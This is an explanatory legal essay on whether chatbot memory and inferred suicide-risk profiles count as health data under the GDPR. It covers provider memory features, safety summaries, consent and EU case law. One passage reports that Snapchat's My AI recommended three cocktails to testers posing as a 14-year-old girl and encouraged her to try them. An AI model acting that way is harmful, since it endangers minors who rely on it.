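# Data-protection law and the inference of mental-health risk from chatbot memory

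## What chatbot memory is and how it becomes a risk profile

Chatbot memory is information from earlier conversations that a chatbot stores or retrieves for use in later ones. The first widely used chatbots built on large language models had no memory, so each conversation, or session, started without any information from previous ones. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in April 2024, and Anthropic's Claude now has one too. The feature was meant to save users from repeating details such as their diet or job.

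Stored conversations can also reveal things about a person that no single session does. Poor sleep, money trouble and low self-esteem are each ordinary topics, but they may be signs of suicide risk when the same person mentions them all within a few weeks. If a provider's software combines such remarks from more than one session and stores an assessment of the user's mental-health risk, that assessment is a cross-session risk profile. In the European Union, it is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and sets conditions for handling information about people, with stricter conditions for information about their health.

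### How a chatbot carries information forward

The simplest form of chatbot memory is a list of saved facts. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, describes the 2024 version as such a list. When a user asked ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, the system added a line to the list. It mostly needed a strong cue like this to save a fact, and saved facts became outdated, as this one did once the trip was over.

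Retrieval leaves the old chats unchanged. When a question seems to call for a search, the system looks through them and adds the matching passages to the model's input. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes such a search for paying users, who can see each search happen and follow citations back to the original chat.

Generated summaries go further, because a model writes new text about the user. Since April 2025, a background process at OpenAI has drawn on many past chats to write and update a description of the user. A much stronger version began on 4 June 2026, according to the technology news site Thurrott. It also revises its entries as time passes, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore". Anthropic used to produce one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. For most users, it has replaced this with separate topics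 that Claude updates during the chat. Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University guide for staff and students.

The fourth mechanism is the safety flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and other detection tools over user content and behaviour to identify accounts or conversations that may involve harm. These flags are for the company's reviewers and don't make the user's next chat more convenient.

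At both companies, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the summary or saved facts that the system derived from it. Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics in memory unless the user turns this on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Anthropic's default is a limited barrier because it applies only to memory entries. The chats themselves stay in the user's history, where paying users can still search them.

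### Using old conversations to detect risk

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had begun to carry safety information from one session to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier remarks that might matter in a rare, high-risk situation. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, apart from personalisation, and uses them only where a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Mental-health experts advised on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account, but OpenAI has not published the number of days.

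OpenAI reports that the change improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, using ChatGPT's default model at the time. These were internal tests on conversations designed to be difficult, and OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model still fails. OpenAI also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual accuracy matters more for the person concerned, because an inaccurate note about suicide risk can affect every later answer for as long as the note lasts.

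OpenAI's help page says that limited safety uses of context continue when a user turns memory off, and can also apply in temporary chats, which otherwise do not create or update memories.

Nearly a dozen US states now require companion-chatbot operators to detect suicidal talk. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article by Hanson for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reviews how well language models do this. They do reasonably well when a user states an intention outright, but are inconsistent with passive remarks. In one test a user wondered about death "but not how or when it would happen", and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Earlier sessions might supply the missing context, which is the best argument for keeping some information from them. But the operator then has to analyse and retain sensitive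 data that the user never supplied as health information, as the same article points out.

### Reviewers, parents and chosen contacts

Some detections lead to human review. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, and may look at patterns of behaviour over time as well as the flagged exchange. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

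OpenAI has built two narrower channels for concerns about self-harm. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the one for adults in May. The user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring then detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be notified. Reviewers then read the conversation, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a message. The sample message in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives the user's name and says that they discussed suicide in a worrying way, but includes no part of the chat.

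When a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, safety notifications to the parent are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Reviewers check concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before a notification goes out, and the parent receives no transcript. Either of them can unlink the accounts. When OpenAI introduced these controls, it was also working out when to call emergency services if it detected a threat to life and could not reach a parent.

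It is hard to establish which of these features operate in the EU. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists parental alerts among its disclosures of personal data, so those do. The policy also refers to deleting individual memories, so some form of memory is available there. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is available in "most countries and territories" without listing them, but it names its Irish subsidiary as the responsible company for some of them, which suggests that EU countries are included. The stronger memory system of June 2026 started in the United States, with other countries to follow. OpenAI has announced neither an EU launch of safety summaries nor an EU exclusion. Anthropic lists its memory features by subscription plan, not by country.

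### How many users show signs of suicidal thinking

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's own estimates from October of that year. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in the conversations of 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people.

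OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign, checking them with clinicians and estimating how often such signs occurred in real traffic. The company warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods change. It also says that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare cases will wrongly flag some people.

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so roughly one flag in eight is right. OpenAI has not published these error rates for its own detectors, and the real ones could be better or worse.

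The user figure is also limited because it counts explicit indicators within conversations. It would probably leave out people whose remarks become worrying only when someone reads several sessions together, and these are the people a cross-session profile is supposed to help.

### One user, five weeks, four designs

Suppose an adult in the EU uses a chatbot for many things. On day 1 she asks about insomnia. On day 15 she mentions that she has lost her job. On day 33, in a third session, she writes that she feels like a burden to her family. She never mentions suicide, but psychologists treat this feeling as a warning sign for it.

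A provider could build its system in four ways. The scores in the table are made up.

| Design | Day 1: insomnia | Day 15: job loss | Day 33: feeling like a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-session detection | Gives sleep advice; keeps no assessment | Gives practical help; keeps no assessment | Responds with care if this session alone triggers detection; keeps no assessment |
| 2. Short-lived safety note | Writes a note on poor sleep with a deletion date | Writes a second note with its own date | Reads the notes that remain, adjusts the reply, writes a third |
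| 3. Lasting risk score | Sets the account's score at 10 | Raises it to 30 | Raises it to 65 and keeps it with no end date |
| 4. Shared alert | Sends nothing to anyone | Sends nothing to anyone | Passes the case to a reviewer, who may notify a contact |

In-session detection is the least intrusive design and the most likely to miss her, because her remark on day 33 is passive. But it can still draw on earlier sessions. If ordinary memory is switched on, the model may have the insomnia and the lost job in its context when she writes the third message. It can then connect all three in its reply, even though the provider has stored no assessment of risk.

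The outcome with safety notes depends almost entirely on two settings, the threshold for writing a note and the retention period. Insomnia is so common that a system reserved for serious signals would write nothing on day 1. It would probably write nothing on day 15 either, and would then have nothing to combine on day 33. A lower threshold catches her, but it also produces notes about a great many people who simply slept badly. If notes last 14 days, both of hers are gone by day 33. If they last 30 days, the note about her job remains but the one about her sleep does not. Keeping the full pattern takes a retention period of at least 33 days. OpenAI's safety summaries use this design, so the missing retention period matters.

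The lasting score would catch the pattern however far apart the signs appeared. It would also remain a year later, when she has a new job and sleeps well, unless somebody has designed a way for it to fall. OpenAI and Anthropic describe nothing like it in their accounts of memory. Data stored with no end date can also outlast the company's plans for it. Character.AI, which runs a platform of companion characters and holds a vast collection of sensitive conversations, some with very young users, filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in mid-October 2026. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, a post for the UK's Foundation for Information Policy Research, warned that the data may now be sold and licensed further.

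A shared alert relies on one of the other designs to detect the risk first. It also involves other people, since a reviewer, perhaps at an outside contractor, reads her words, and her sister or a friend may learn that she is in trouble. OpenAI's Trusted Contact responds to talk of suicide, so her remark on day 33 might well not trigger it. An alert based on the three sessions together would go beyond what OpenAI describes for that feature.

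### The GDPR's terms and its reach

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A user's chats qualify because they are linked to her account. A machine's guess about her also qualifies. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts.

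Processing means practically anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, using, disclosing or erasing it. A provider that uses in-session detection is therefore processing her data even though it keeps no assessment.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how data is processed, and it carries most of the duties under the GDPR. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for ChatGPT users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor. If a small firm builds a companion app on another company's model, the firm will usually be the controller and the other company will be its processor for that app.

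Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or behaviour. The lasting score clearly qualifies. The safety note seems to qualify too, even if a provider argues that it merely records facts, such as a user losing her job, because picking out that fact as relevant to suicide risk is already an evaluation. The definition does not require the result to be stored, so in-session detection can be profiling even if it produces no cross-session risk profile. An automated evaluation is still profiling if a human later reviews it.

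Article 6 of the GDPR requires all processing to have one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. National regulators, which the GDPR calls supervisory authorities, enforce these rules and can fine a company or order it to stop processing. They include Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

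Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the servers are. Many chatbot makers have no such establishment, but the GDPR still applies to them if they meet either of two tests in Article 3(2). Both tests concern people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality. The first is whether the company offers them goods or services, paid or free. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough to meet this test, but prices in euros or marketing aimed at EU customers would suggest that the company meets it. The second is whether the company monitors their behaviour, as far as it takes place in the EU. The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, mention tracking people online and then profiling them to predict their behaviour.

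The second test could apply to a provider that never sought European customers. A companion app that scores its users' state of mind after every session tracks their behaviour over time to evaluate it, which probably counts as monitoring when those users are in the EU. The case is weaker for an app that only reacts within a session. A company that falls under Article 3(2) must in most cases appoint a representative in the EU. It also cannot use the one-stop-shop rule, which gives a company a lead regulator in the country of its main EU establishment, so it may face several national authorities at once.

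## Deciding whether an inferred risk is health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35 adds that this status can be past, current or future. Health data is one of the special categories of data, which also include data on religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9(1) prohibits processing data in these categories unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The best-known exception is explicit consent.

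A provider that handles ordinary personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, and can often rely on its own legitimate interests. To handle health data, it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests. A provider that wants to store notes about its users' suicide risk therefore has a strong reason to argue that the notes are not health data.

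The case against the company is that an assessment of suicide risk relates to a person's mental health, and that data revealing health only by deduction still count as health data. On this argument, a cross-session risk profile is health data even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis, a doctor or suicide.

### Whether suicide risk is a matter of health

Some people with no mental illness think about suicide after a bankruptcy or a death in the family. A provider could therefore argue that its suicide-risk label records a danger rather than a medical condition.

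The GDPR's definition of health data gives little support to a company that says its risk label is not health data. The definition refers to health status, which is wider than illness, and recital 35 extends it to future health. A prediction that a user may soon harm herself is a statement about her future mental and physical state. The company's name for the label doesn't change what a reader can learn from it.

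The Dutch government has also read the term broadly. In March 2026, members of parliament asked about companies that sell data on women's menstrual cycles, fertility and pregnancies. State secretary Van Bruggen replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), that such information will as a rule be special-category data. His reading covers menstruation and pregnancy, which are not illnesses either. He left individual cases to the Dutch regulator, so his answer is a non-binding government interpretation of the law.

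This step is still untested for psychological assessments. The leading judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) on special categories concern a partner's name, medicine orders and web browsing. A label such as "high suicide risk" still seems safe to classify as health data. Milder labels are harder to classify. If a chatbot notes that a user sounds frustrated, it has recorded a passing mood, and it's doubtful that this reveals anything about her health. Three months of entries about low mood would be more likely to reveal something about it.

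### Health facts that follow by deduction

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, the CJEU rejected a narrow reading of Article 9(1) that a company could previously have used against the second step. The article bans the processing of data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin and of data "concerning" health or a person's sex life. "Concerning" seems to require a closer link than "revealing", so on the narrow reading perhaps only explicitly medical data would count as health data.

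OT ran an environmental organisation in Lithuania that received public money. National law required him to declare his private interests, including the name of any spouse or partner, and provided for much of the declaration to be published online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The CJEU accepted that "revealing" and "concerning", the two words the GDPR uses to describe sensitive data, differ in meaning, but it declined to draw a legal distinction between them. This was partly because the definition of health data itself uses the word "reveal", and partly because the GDPR aims for a high level of protection, which would be weakened if indirect disclosures fell outside the stricter rules.

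That ruling concerned published information, from which anyone with an internet connection could make the deduction. The CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), better known as *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy involved, concerned ordinary customer orders. It therefore makes it much harder for a provider to argue that notes read only by its own safety software reveal nothing to anybody.

A pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued to stop him until customers could consent in advance to the processing of their health data. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and the details of the product. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether this information was health data if the medicine needed no prescription, because the customer might be buying it for someone else. The CJEU held that it was, because the order links a person to a medicine and the conditions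 it treats. The information counts as health data if it can reveal someone's health through "collation or deduction", even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

A cross-session profile makes the same kind of link, connecting an account to certain remarks and those remarks to their meaning as warning signs. In *Lindenapotheke*, however, the medicine's purpose was known, and the doubt was about who would take it. For the user who mentioned insomnia, a lost job and feeling like a burden, the doubt is about whether the remarks indicate a mental-health risk. The Court set no minimum probability for that, so a provider could argue that a question about sleep and the mention of a lost job are, even together, too little evidence to reveal a mental-health condition.

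That argument works only until the software stores "elevated suicide risk" against her account. After that, the label itself contains the health information, and nobody has to deduce it.

The judgment also covers the health of people other than the user. If the order or a message about it allows someone to identify a family member and draw conclusions about that person's health, that information is health data too. Chatbot users often talk about their relatives. A memory entry saying that a named brother has stopped eating since his divorce may be health data about him, even though he has no account and has not agreed to anything.

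### How context can make an innocent fact revealing

In *Beslissing 153/2025* (2025), Belgium's data-protection authority, the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit, applied *Lindenapotheke* in a case about routine customer emails. The complainant regularly bought a medical aid from the web shop of an interest group for people with a particular disease. After each purchase, the group sent an automatic email that named the product and asked for a review. The group said that it could not switch the emails off for one customer and that it had a legitimate interest in checking its products.

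The authority found that a reader of the email could deduce that the customer had the disease. In that case the group would need an Article 9 exception on top of its legitimate interest. The finding was preliminary, made without full proceedings, and led only to a warning that the group might be breaking the law. The group had already responded to *Lindenapotheke* by removing product names from its emails and turning off the automatic ones. It was also considering whether to ask customers for explicit consent.

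The finding depended on the seller being a patients' group, and the same email from a general retailer might have revealed much less about the buyer. Where a safety note is stored matters in a similar way. "The user lost her job on day 15" is an ordinary fact in a chatbot's general memory, where it may help the chatbot to suggest vacancies. In a file that the provider keeps for suicide risk, the same sentence reveals to any reader that the system flagged her as a possible risk. OpenAI's description of its safety summaries as short and factual therefore doesn't take them outside Article 9.

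### Wrong inferences and unintended ones

In the earlier example of a service with a million users, most of the detector's flags were wrong. A provider might argue that a false flag reveals nothing about someone's health because that person is not at risk.

In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU repeated a point from its earlier judgment on Meta, that the Article 9 ban applies whether or not the information is correct. Every flag in the example, right or wrong, is therefore health data. If only correct flags counted, the company with the least accurate detector would have the fewest duties under Article 9, and the people it mislabelled would have the least protection.

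The controller's intention doesn't matter either. A pharmacist who only wants to sell medicines still processes health data, and the Court said that the ban applies whatever the stated purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid it by describing a risk score as a safety measure. The rule has more effect on raw chats and general memory, where the company may receive health information without seeking it, than on a risk-scoring system, which exists to find signs of suicide risk.

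### Mixed data

Health information is usually mixed with other information, as when one message asks for a soup recipe and mentions a panic attack. The CJEU considered such a mixture on a very large scale in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023. Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. A minority of those sites related to sensitive subjects. Germany's competition authority prohibited the practice unless users consented, and Meta challenged the decision.

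The Court held that the ban can extend to a whole set of data if even one item in it is sensitive, particularly when a company collects the data in one block and can't separate the items at that point.

A chat message fits this description well. The provider receives the whole message and can't know that it mentions a panic attack until the message has been processed. Memory is different because the system writes it afterwards and can leave information out. Anthropic's default of keeping health topics out of Claude's memory entries is this kind of separation, if the filter works.

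### The Snapchat judgment

On 17 September 2026, in case 33 O 120/24, the Cologne Regional Court applied these rules to My AI, a chatbot inside the Snapchat app, which is open to users from the age of 13. The vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, had sued Snap Group Limited, which contracts with German Snapchat users and is a subsidiary of the American company Snap Inc.

According to Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, a notice before the first chat with My AI told users that their input might be used to personalise advertising, among other things. In its list of demands, *Anlage zur Klage gegen Snap Group Limited* (2024), the vzbv asked the court to forbid this use of My AI data without a legal basis. It also objected to advertising consent boxes that Snap had ticked in advance, and complained that minors' accounts had alcohol and gambling preselected as advertising topics. Testers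 for the vzbv had posed as a 14-year-old girl and asked My AI for the best cocktail. My AI named three and encouraged her to try them.

Snap argued that the claim was against the wrong company because its American parent processed the data. It also pointed to a privacy page that advised users not to share confidential or sensitive information. It said that its internal rules barred advertising alcohol and gambling to minors, and that the chatbot's replies were answers to questions, not advertisements. The court did not accept the argument about the parent company, the news agency dpa reported in the Rhein-Zeitung. It left open whether the replies were advertisements, because it found at least a risk that Snap would show minors advertising for alcohol and gambling. It upheld the vzbv's claim in full.

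The court's reasoning about volunteered data matters most for other chatbots. My AI did not ask anyone about their health or religion, but the court held that Article 9 applied because Snap's design encouraged people to share personal information. The opening message told them they could ask all kinds of questions. The advice on the privacy page was a recommendation, not a prohibition, and the court assumed that most users would never open the page. It added that teenagers are less aware than adults of the dangers of sharing sensitive information, and so are more likely to share it.

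The court said that once Article 9 applied, Snap could not rely on the general legal bases in Article 6. It needed an Article 9 exception, in this case explicit consent, which it did not have. The court extended this to mixtures of sensitive and ordinary data, citing the *Meta Platforms* judgment. The passage that Föhlisch quotes does not mention whether the company could have separated the two, so the Cologne court's version of the rule looks stricter than the one in *Meta Platforms*.

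The judgment is from a court of first instance and was not yet final in mid-October 2026. The Rhein-Zeitung, citing *Der Spiegel*, reported that Snap wanted to appeal. The case also concerned advertising, which is much harder to defend than suicide prevention. That difference may help a safety provider find an exception, but the purpose of the processing does not affect whether data concern health.

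The quoted reasoning also dealt only with what people typed, not with anything Snap's software had inferred about them. The CJEU's judgments fill that gap because they cover facts that a company could deduce. A provider that loses on both points has no obvious way left to argue that a suicide-risk profile is ordinary data.

### The objection that every chat log becomes sensitive

If a remark about tiredness can reveal someone's health by deduction, then practically every long chat history is special-category data, and so are most email accounts and supermarket receipts. Critics of this broad reading can fairly object that a category containing nearly everything no longer singles out especially sensitive data. They can add that people will stop reading requests for explicit consent if every service has to make them.

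The premise is largely right for general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI estimates that some of its users write about suicide every week, and many more people must ask about ordinary illnesses. A large provider therefore knows that some of its chat logs contain health data, even if it doesn't know which logs do.

Before the *Meta Platforms* judgment, Advocate General Rantos advised the Court to apply a narrower test, which tied the ban to whether data "allow user profiling based on the sensitive characteristics" that the GDPR lists. Under his opinion, as summarised in Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-252/21 Meta Platforms and Others*, the data may do so alone or in combination. This test would exclude a stray remark that supports no profile, but it would exclude much less for a chatbot company, because a language model that can read a year of conversations can build a profile from almost any of them.

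The Cologne Higher Regional Court, which would normally hear Snap's appeal, took a different approach in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. It accepted that the posts included sensitive data, some of it about minors, but said that this did not tip the balance of interests against Meta, which had taken effective measures to reduce the intrusion. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2025) calls that statement incomprehensible, and it is hard to reconcile with the Regional Court's view that Article 9 leaves no room for a general balance of interests. The facts were also very different. Meta used posts that search engines could already find, announced its plans long in advance and let people object, whereas chatbot users write in what they take to be a private conversation.

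None of this gives a clear lower limit. The phrase "capable of revealing" also widens the category as software improves and can deduce more from the same words. The objection is therefore a good reason to want a limit for raw conversations, but a suicide-risk label would be health data wherever a court drew the line.

### Raw chats, ordinary memory and risk labels

A raw chat is health data if its words reveal something about health, directly or by a reasonable deduction. The user's question about insomnia on day 1 probably qualifies by itself. She may have asked for a friend, but a person buying medicine may also be buying it for someone else, and in *Lindenapotheke* a probability that the medicine was for the buyer was enough. Her message about the lost job does not qualify. "I feel like a burden to my family" is a borderline case, since it can be a warning sign but many people also say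 such things on a bad day.

Whether ordinary memory contains health data depends on what the system wrote. "Prefers vegetarian recipes" is harmless in most contexts. "Has trouble sleeping" is health data, even though nobody meant to build a medical file. A generated summary can also reveal more than the chats behind it, because the model may combine a user's scattered remarks into a statement she never made, such as "has been under strain since losing her job", which is then stored under her name.

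A deliberate risk label is the clearest of the three. The provider has decided what to look for, and the result is an assessment of a user's mental health. All four designs produce such an assessment at some point:

| Design | What the system produces | Is it health data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In-session detection | A brief result such as "possible suicide risk", which it then discards | Yes, for as long as the system uses it |
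| 2. Short-lived safety note | A dated note in a file on suicide risk | Yes, including ordinary facts that the file puts in context |
| 3. Lasting risk score | A number for each account | Yes, and probably at low values too |
| 4. Shared alert | A message that the user may be in danger | Yes, even without any part of the chat |

Article 9 also covers in-session detection, because it bans all processing of health data, not only storage. If a result exists for half a second and changes the chatbot's reply, the provider has still used health data. Keeping the data so briefly does help the provider comply with other rules, such as those on storage.

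Even a low stored score is arguably health data, because health status includes good health and a score of 2 out of 100 means that the system found no sign of trouble. If so, the provider holds health data about every account with a score, not only about the few users it considers at risk. A provider that writes notes only about users above a high threshold stores far less, although it still has to scan everyone's messages to find them.

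### A proposal to look at the processing

In *Mental data protection and the GDPR* (2022), Marcello Ienca and Gianclaudio Malgieri define mental data as any data that can be organised and processed to infer a person's mental states, including thoughts, emotions and intentions. This definition can cover almost anything, from a brain scan to typing speed. They argue that the GDPR may be adequate to address the risks if those who apply it consider the characteristics of the processing as well as the category of data. They also call for a special impact assessment for the processing of mental data.

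The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the category approach. First, some inferences about the mind have nothing to do with health. A system that infers when a user is lonely enough to buy a subscription may not involve her health status, so Article 9 may not apply even though the intrusion is serious. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* similarly objects that the law largely treats brain recordings as ordinary personal data. Second, the proposal explains that the same sentence about being a burden seems less troubling in an old chat than in a scoring system because the company uses it differently.

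This proposal is a more convincing account of the risk than the list in Article 9. It can't replace the list, though, because the legislators wrote the ban around categories and the CJEU applies it regardless of purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid Article 9 by processing its risk notes in a less intrusive way. The proposal is most useful for cases that the list misses or handles badly, such as mood labels that fall short of health data and raw chats that happen to contain it. In those cases, a regulator could expect stronger safeguards if the provider combines sessions, predicts behaviour or acts on the result.

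## Finding a legal ground for the profile

A suicide-risk profile is health data, so the provider needs both an Article 6 legal basis and an Article 9 exception. The Article 6 basis is usually easier to find. A provider that profiles users without asking them will probably have no Article 9 exception unless another law supplies one.

The CJEU confirmed in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21), decided in December 2023, that a controller processing health data needs both an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and a legal basis under Article 6. ZQ worked in the IT department of a German medical service that assesses fitness for work for public health insurers. While he was on long-term sick leave, his insurer asked the service to assess him, so his own employer wrote a medical report on him. He sued for damages. The Court accepted that the exception for health care and fitness-for-work assessments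 could cover the report, but held that the service also needed a basis in Article 6.

The Cologne Regional Court saw the relation differently in the Snap judgment, saying that the general bases in Article 6 are unavailable once Article 9 applies. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, takes a position between the two in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* (2024), a response to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities. Under the draft, a company that relies on legitimate interests for sensitive data must satisfy both articles. Korff agrees that most Article 9 exceptions add conditions to an Article 6 basis. But he argues that legitimate interests can support the use of sensitive data in only three situations: when a political, philosophical, religious or trade-union body handles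 data about its members and contacts, when people have manifestly made the data public themselves, and when the controller needs the data for legal claims.

German courts have to follow the CJEU's reading. The disagreement rarely changes the result for a risk profile, because a provider without an Article 9 exception cannot lawfully create one under any of the three views.

### The Article 6 basis

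Legitimate interests are the most promising basis for safety work. The provider has to name a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the user's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Preventing a suicide is a strong interest, and one that most users would share when they felt better. According to PPC Land's *Belgian court overturns data fine in direct marketing ruling*, a Belgian court found that the Belgian authority had not adequately weighed a similar benefit, the health benefits of early detection. The court also said that people's interests do not automatically prevail because they did not expect the processing. It considered this especially relevant when, among other things, a company processes no sensitive information, so it is of limited help to a provider that looks for suicide risk.

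The balancing test is easiest to satisfy when the provider detects risk only within a session and stores no assessment of the user. It gets harder as the provider keeps more information or shares it with more people. The provider must also be able to show its reasoning. act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025* lists poorly documented legitimate-interest assessments among the recurring problems the Belgian authority's inspectors found in AI projects.

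The other legal bases are less useful. The contract basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, as the CJEU held in *Meta Platforms*, and a chatbot does not need to score users' suicide risk to suggest recipes. Private companies rarely perform a public task. The legal-obligation basis would apply if a statute required companies to detect suicide risk.

### Explicit consent

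Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For health data it must also be explicit, so the user has to make an express statement, for example by ticking an empty box beside the words "You may look for signs of suicide risk in my chats and keep a note of them for 30 days." A user does not consent to a profile merely by accepting a provider's general terms or by telling the chatbot how she feels.

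Consent is freely given only if the user has a real choice. A provider will find it hard to justify barring users who refuse risk detection, because the chatbot works without a profile. In *Meta Platforms* the CJEU said that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service. If necessary, the company can offer them an equivalent version for an appropriate fee.

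So some users will refuse consent, and they may include people who also hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. A provider can leave these users out of a system of notes or scores, but it can't fully exclude them from in-session detection. If one of them writes that she wants to die, the model will still detect this, because it has to process the meaning of a message to answer it.

Korff's way around this problem is to argue that a contract always involves consent that is effectively explicit, so Article 9 does not restrict the contract basis, although the controller must apply the necessity test strictly. On this view, a provider could use the user's remark to answer her, since she asked for that service, but could not keep a score. The EDPB disagrees. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, it points out that the list in Article 9(2) does not include contracts, and it tells companies to obtain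 explicit consent if nothing on the list fits. The EDPB's reading is closer to the text, but it has the awkward result that a provider needs an exception just for its chatbot to give a caring reply. A regulator probably wouldn't punish a provider for that, but this is a guess about enforcement and does not give the provider a legal ground.

The timing of the request also matters. Suppose the provider in the running example first asks for consent on day 33, after the user has written that she feels like a burden. By then it has already processed her health data to decide that it should ask. She may also agree to anything that looks like help. Distress does not automatically make her consent invalid, and national law decides when someone lacks the capacity to consent. But the provider has to prove that the consent was valid, which is much easier if she gave it when she signed up.

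She can also withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If she withdraws it on day 34, the provider has to stop, even if it suspects that the withdrawal is a bad sign. Some psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment that they expect to refuse during a crisis. The GDPR has no equivalent, so she can't tell the provider on day 1 to ignore a later withdrawal.

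Consent is an unlikely ground for OpenAI's safety summaries if the company introduces them in the EU in their current form. OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety after a user turns memory off, so the memory setting can't serve as consent. The company would need to offer a separate choice that stops the summaries, or rely on another exception.

Another gap in consent is that a user can agree to the processing of her own health data but not her brother's, so her consent does not cover a memory entry about him.

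Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service's data processing from age 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. Germany kept 16, while France chose 15 and Belgium 13. For younger children, a parent must consent or authorise the child's consent. Article 8 strictly covers only consent as an Article 6 basis, but applying a lower standard to health data would make little sense.

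Under Recital 38, parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A children's helpline that ran its own chatbot could rely on this, but the provider of a general chatbot that teenagers happen to confide in probably could not. Even where parental consent is unnecessary, the provider still needs an Article 9 exception.

### Vital interests

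A provider usually cannot rely on the exception for vital interests, even for suicide prevention. Article 9(2)(c) allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life only if the person whose data it is "is physically or legally incapable of giving consent". The matching basis in Article 6 has no such condition, so a provider can satisfy Article 6 and still fail under Article 9.

A person who is typing messages can normally answer a request for consent, and suicidal thoughts do not by themselves take away her legal capacity. The exception therefore fits only a small number of emergencies, such as when a user writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops making sense. The provider could use what it knows to send her an ambulance, but it could not use the exception to scan everyone's messages for such emergencies, since nearly all users are capable of consenting.

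The CJEU has also rejected the general argument that a platform may process data because doing so might save lives. In *Meta Platforms*, it held that the operator of a social network, whose business is essentially commercial, can't rely on the vital-interests basis in Article 6 in a purely abstract and preventive way for processing such as Meta's. Meta was combining data from across the web, which is much harder to justify as a life-saving measure than searching for suicidal messages. Still, the Court's objection to prevention in the abstract applies to any system that profiles all users because a few may be in danger.

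If a user threatens to kill a former partner, the partner's life is at stake, but the data belongs to the user. Because he is able to consent and won't, the vital-interests exception is unavailable. If the threat reveals nothing about his health, however, the provider needs no Article 9 exception to act on it.

### Health care and professional secrecy

Article 9(2)(h) covers preventive medicine, diagnosis, and health or social care. The processing must be based on EU or national law or on a contract with a health professional. Article 9(3) also requires a professional under a duty of secrecy to handle the data or take responsibility for it, unless someone else with a legal duty of secrecy handles it.

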